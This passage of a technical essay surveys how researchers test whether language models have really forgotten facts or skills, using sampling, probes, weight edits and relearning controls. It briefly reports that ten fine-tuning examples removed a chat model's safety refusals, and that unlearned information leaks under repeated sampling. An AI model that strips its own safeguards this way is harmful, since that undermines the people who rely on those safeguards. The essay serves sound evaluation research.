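If each reply independently has a probability $p = 0.01$ of showing the missing skill, the chance that at least one of 64 replies shows it is 47%. One study found that almost all existing unlearning methods looked successful under greedy decoding but leaked more of the information they were meant to remove as the number of samples grew.

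One of their examples also shows why sampling needs a control. Models were asked for the new number of a Polish bus route, formerly 666. Three models that had unlearned the news article gave useless replies under greedy decoding but produced the right number, 669, at least once in 64 samples. So did the control, a model retrained without the material. A single right answer among many samples may be a guess. On a four-option question, 64 random guesses would almost certainly include the right letter.

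Sampling wouldn't separate Models A and B either. With the original prompt, each has a 93% chance of writing "Canberra" at least once in 64 attempts. To tell them apart, the evaluator has to compare how often the right and wrong cities appear, which is a noisier version of the ranking test. Sampling is most useful for long answers, where nobody can list the plausible alternatives in advance.

If the right answer never appears in 1,000 independent samples, its probability is almost certainly below about 0.3%. This doesn't prove that the model has lost the fact. Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 factual questions from three open models. For 56% of the questions, every sample was wrong. They then added the right answer to the samples and scored all the answers using the model's internal activations. For 9% of the questions, the right answer scored highest even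 though the model had never generated it.

### Reading internal activations

Gekhman and colleagues obtained those scores with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read information from the numbers inside a network as it processes text. On average, ranking answers by the probe's scores revealed 40% more knowledge than ranking them by the best score based on output probabilities. The gap ranged from 14% for a Llama model to 57% for a Gemma model.

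Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2024) used probes on lost skills earlier, in *Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models*. They turned 21 benchmarks into two-option questions and fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on the right answers to one benchmark at a time. Then, to make it forget the task, they trained it on the same questions with randomly chosen answers.

The model learned to answer the training questions almost at random, but the effect on new questions varied widely by task. Accuracy fell towards the 50% guessing rate on tests of whether one sentence follows from another, but was still 86% on ARC-Easy and 69% on PIQA. The amount forgotten depended more on the task used for testing than on the task used for training with random answers. For example, training on random answers to science questions barely affected accuracy on other science questions but sharply reduced it on the sentence test.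 Accuracy tended to fall more on tasks where the model had been less confident, which fits the idea that answers with small margins are lost first, though confidence didn't predict which individual questions the model would get wrong.

Probes could still distinguish right answers from wrong ones about as well as before, even on tasks where the model's own answers had become random. Zhang and colleagues conclude that this kind of forgetting is shallow. They are probably right for these tasks, but a probe trained on labelled examples can learn part of a task by itself. Their comparison with the same probe on the original model doesn't show how much the probe learned. Measuring that would require a probe on a model that never had the skill.

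In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) trained speech recognition models on German and then switched them to French until they could no longer use German audio. Probes on the early layers identified German speech sounds better in these models than in control models trained only on French. The probes also did better on models trained on English before French than on the French-only models, so part of the advantage came from earlier training on any related language.

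Another solution is to keep the missing skill out of the probe's training data. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) used an artificial language in which every symbol has several equivalent spellings. They pretrained small transformers on all the spellings, then fine-tuned them with half of the spellings deleted. They trained a probe to identify symbols from the remaining spellings only and tested it on the deleted ones. The models soon stopped writing the deleted spellings, but the probe kept recognizing them until fine-tuning had gone on for orders of magnitude longer.

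Loss showed the same delay when the researchers measured it on carefully chosen text. Loss on the deleted spellings rose quickly. But when those spellings appeared only in the context and the model had to predict a permitted one, loss stayed close to the best possible value until the internal representations began to change. Loss can therefore distinguish the ability to write a form from the ability to understand it, if different parts of the text test the two abilities.

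The two kinds of forgetting also depended differently on the learning rate $\eta$. The time until the models stopped writing the deleted spellings was proportional to $1/\eta$, as expected if training pushes steadily in one direction. The time until the representations decayed was proportional to $1/\eta^2$, as expected if they decay through the accumulated noise of many updates. At a third of the learning rate, the models would therefore take three times as long to stop writing the spellings, and the representations would take nine times as long to decay.

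A successful probe shows that information is present, but the model may have no way to use it. A failed probe is weaker evidence, because the information may be in another layer or in a form that a simple classifier can't read. Editing the weights can give better evidence. Palit and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B on new facts until it recalled far fewer old ones. They then removed the single strongest direction from the change in each weight matrix, and recall of the old facts largely returned. Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. The edit used no old facts, so it can't have taught them to the model.

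### Retraining briefly

The best-known recovery experiment is by Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. They invented 200,000 people, each with six facts such as a birthday and an employer. They pretrained a model on statements about 100,000 of them and trained it to answer questions about the same people. Then they trained it on questions about 20,000 people who weren't in its earlier training data. Within 150 steps, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

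To find out whether the facts were gone, the researchers took copies of the model at many stages, retrained each for one pass over half of the old questions, and tested it on the other half. Copies from the first 150 steps recovered to nearly 100%, and a copy from the end of the new training still reached 96%. The retraining used about 300,000 questions, if there was one for each fact, but none contained the tested facts. A model can't work out one invented person's birthday from another's, so the facts must have survived. The fall was measured by first-token accuracy and the recovery by exact answers, which are harder, so the mismatch doesn't exaggerate the recovery.

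Zheng and colleagues explain the fall as a loss of "task alignment", meaning the ability to apply existing knowledge to a task. They write performance as the sum of alignment and knowledge, but they can't mean this literally, because a model that still had nearly all its knowledge scored only 10%. Two of their results give the idea better support. The first 150 steps changed the weights in nearly the same directions as the earlier question training, which suggests that these steps mainly undid that training. Keeping the bottom layers fixed also raised accuracy on the old task from 11% to 44%, while the other methods they tried that didn't use stored data reached at most 22%.

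In a second experiment from the same study, ten training examples that turned Llama-2-7B-chat into an obedient assistant cut its safety score from 100% to 0%. Training it for ten passes on ten harmful requests paired with refusals brought the score back to about 99%. This may not be recovery, because refusing is a simple behaviour that a model without safety training might also learn from ten examples. The researchers didn't report testing such a model for comparison. The biography experiment doesn't have this problem, because its retraining data can't supply the test answers.

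### Choosing the control for relearning

Comparing a retrained model with one that starts from random weights isn't enough to show that a skill was hidden rather than missing. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained chess models without ever rewarding them for predicting replies to check. When they added that training at the end, the models needed at most 0.78% of the data that a new model needed to reach the same level, or 7.5% including a warm-up period. The models had already learned much of what they needed from the rest of the game, but someone who saw only this comparison might conclude that the skill had been there all along.

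The right control is a model with the same general training that never had the skill. Marosi and Antal compared such models with others that had learned to respond to check in chess and then lost that skill. Both groups started from the same probability of making a legal move, but the models that had never had the skill needed 5 to 20 times as much data to learn it. For a grammar skill in models of web text, the ratio was only 0.8 to 2.7, so relearning speed didn't clearly show whether a model had once had the skill. The methods for removing the skill had also worked less well in those models.

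Another, cleaner test resumed training with no examples of the missing skill. Within 12 steps, chess models that had unlearned the skill gave legal escapes 81 to 91% of the probability they divided between legal escapes and moves that left the king in danger. In models that had never had the skill, this share changed by less than three percentage points.

Among 207 runs that started close to the lowest score, the starting score hardly predicted how much data a model would need to recover the skill. It put pairs of runs in the right order 53% of the time, which is near chance, while an estimate based on the model's loss on other text did so 85% of the time. Loss can therefore complement task success here, though the estimate also requires a reference model trained with the skill.

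Plantinga and colleagues found a smaller effect in speech models, using good controls. Models that had lost German relearned it in 14.3% fewer steps than models that had heard only French, and 12.8% fewer than those that had heard English first. They still had to relearn most of what they needed. The psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus described this kind of faster relearning in people in 1885 and called it savings.

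Slow relearning doesn't prove erasure either. In the artificial language of Luo, Lee and colleagues, the models always took longer to start writing the simplest deleted forms again than a new network took to learn them, even while the probe could still detect them. Fine-tuning had made those forms so improbable that retraining first had to undo the suppression. Models recovered the more complex forms faster than a new network learned them, but after very long fine-tuning this advantage remained only at the top level of the grammar. These comparisons come from a single run.

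The result can depend on the choice of retraining text. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), a model unlearned facts about invented authors. Retraining on text about the same topic restored nothing in one setting, even after many steps, while text with the same sentence structure restored the facts after a few. An evaluator who had tried only the same-topic text would have reported that the facts were gone.

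Retraining a model on the missing answer is the least informative test of recovery, because the training can itself teach the answer. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) edited a model so that it no longer produced a secret string. Training on the string brought it back in one to three steps, but the unedited model also needed two steps to pass the same threshold, and this comparison included no model that had never seen the string. In a second test, the edited model was trained for fifty steps on other text, which couldn't teach it the string. It never gave the string a probability above 0.0026, and a randomly initialized control stayed below 0.016. The edited model therefore showed no sign of recovery in the second test, although a probe could still read the secret perfectly.

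### Why narrow fine-tuning comes undone

A skill can return after unrelated training if the habit that hid it is fragile. *A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility* (ICML 2026) studied this fragility in Pythia-70M, a model with 70 million weights. The experiments fine-tuned it on mixtures with different shares of narrow data, then resumed training on general text and followed the loss on the narrow data. For a weight update $\Delta$, that loss changes by about

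$$\Delta L \approx g^{\top}\Delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^{\top}H\,\Delta$$

where $g$ is the slope of the loss on the narrow data and $H$ its curvature. The first term is positive when general training pushes directly against the fine-tuning. The second can raise the loss even when there is no such conflict, if the model sits in a narrow valley and the update carries it up the side.

The curvature term mattered more as the share of narrow data rose, and the valley was steep specifically in the direction the model moved when training returned to general text. Mixing general text into fine-tuning should therefore make the new behaviour last longer, as it is already known to do. The paper used loss to measure how the new behaviour faded, but did not measure whether older skills came back. If they do come back in the same runs, a recovery test on general text would work best on models with the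 narrowest fine-tuning, and failure to recover a skill in a model with mixed training would be weaker evidence that the skill is gone.
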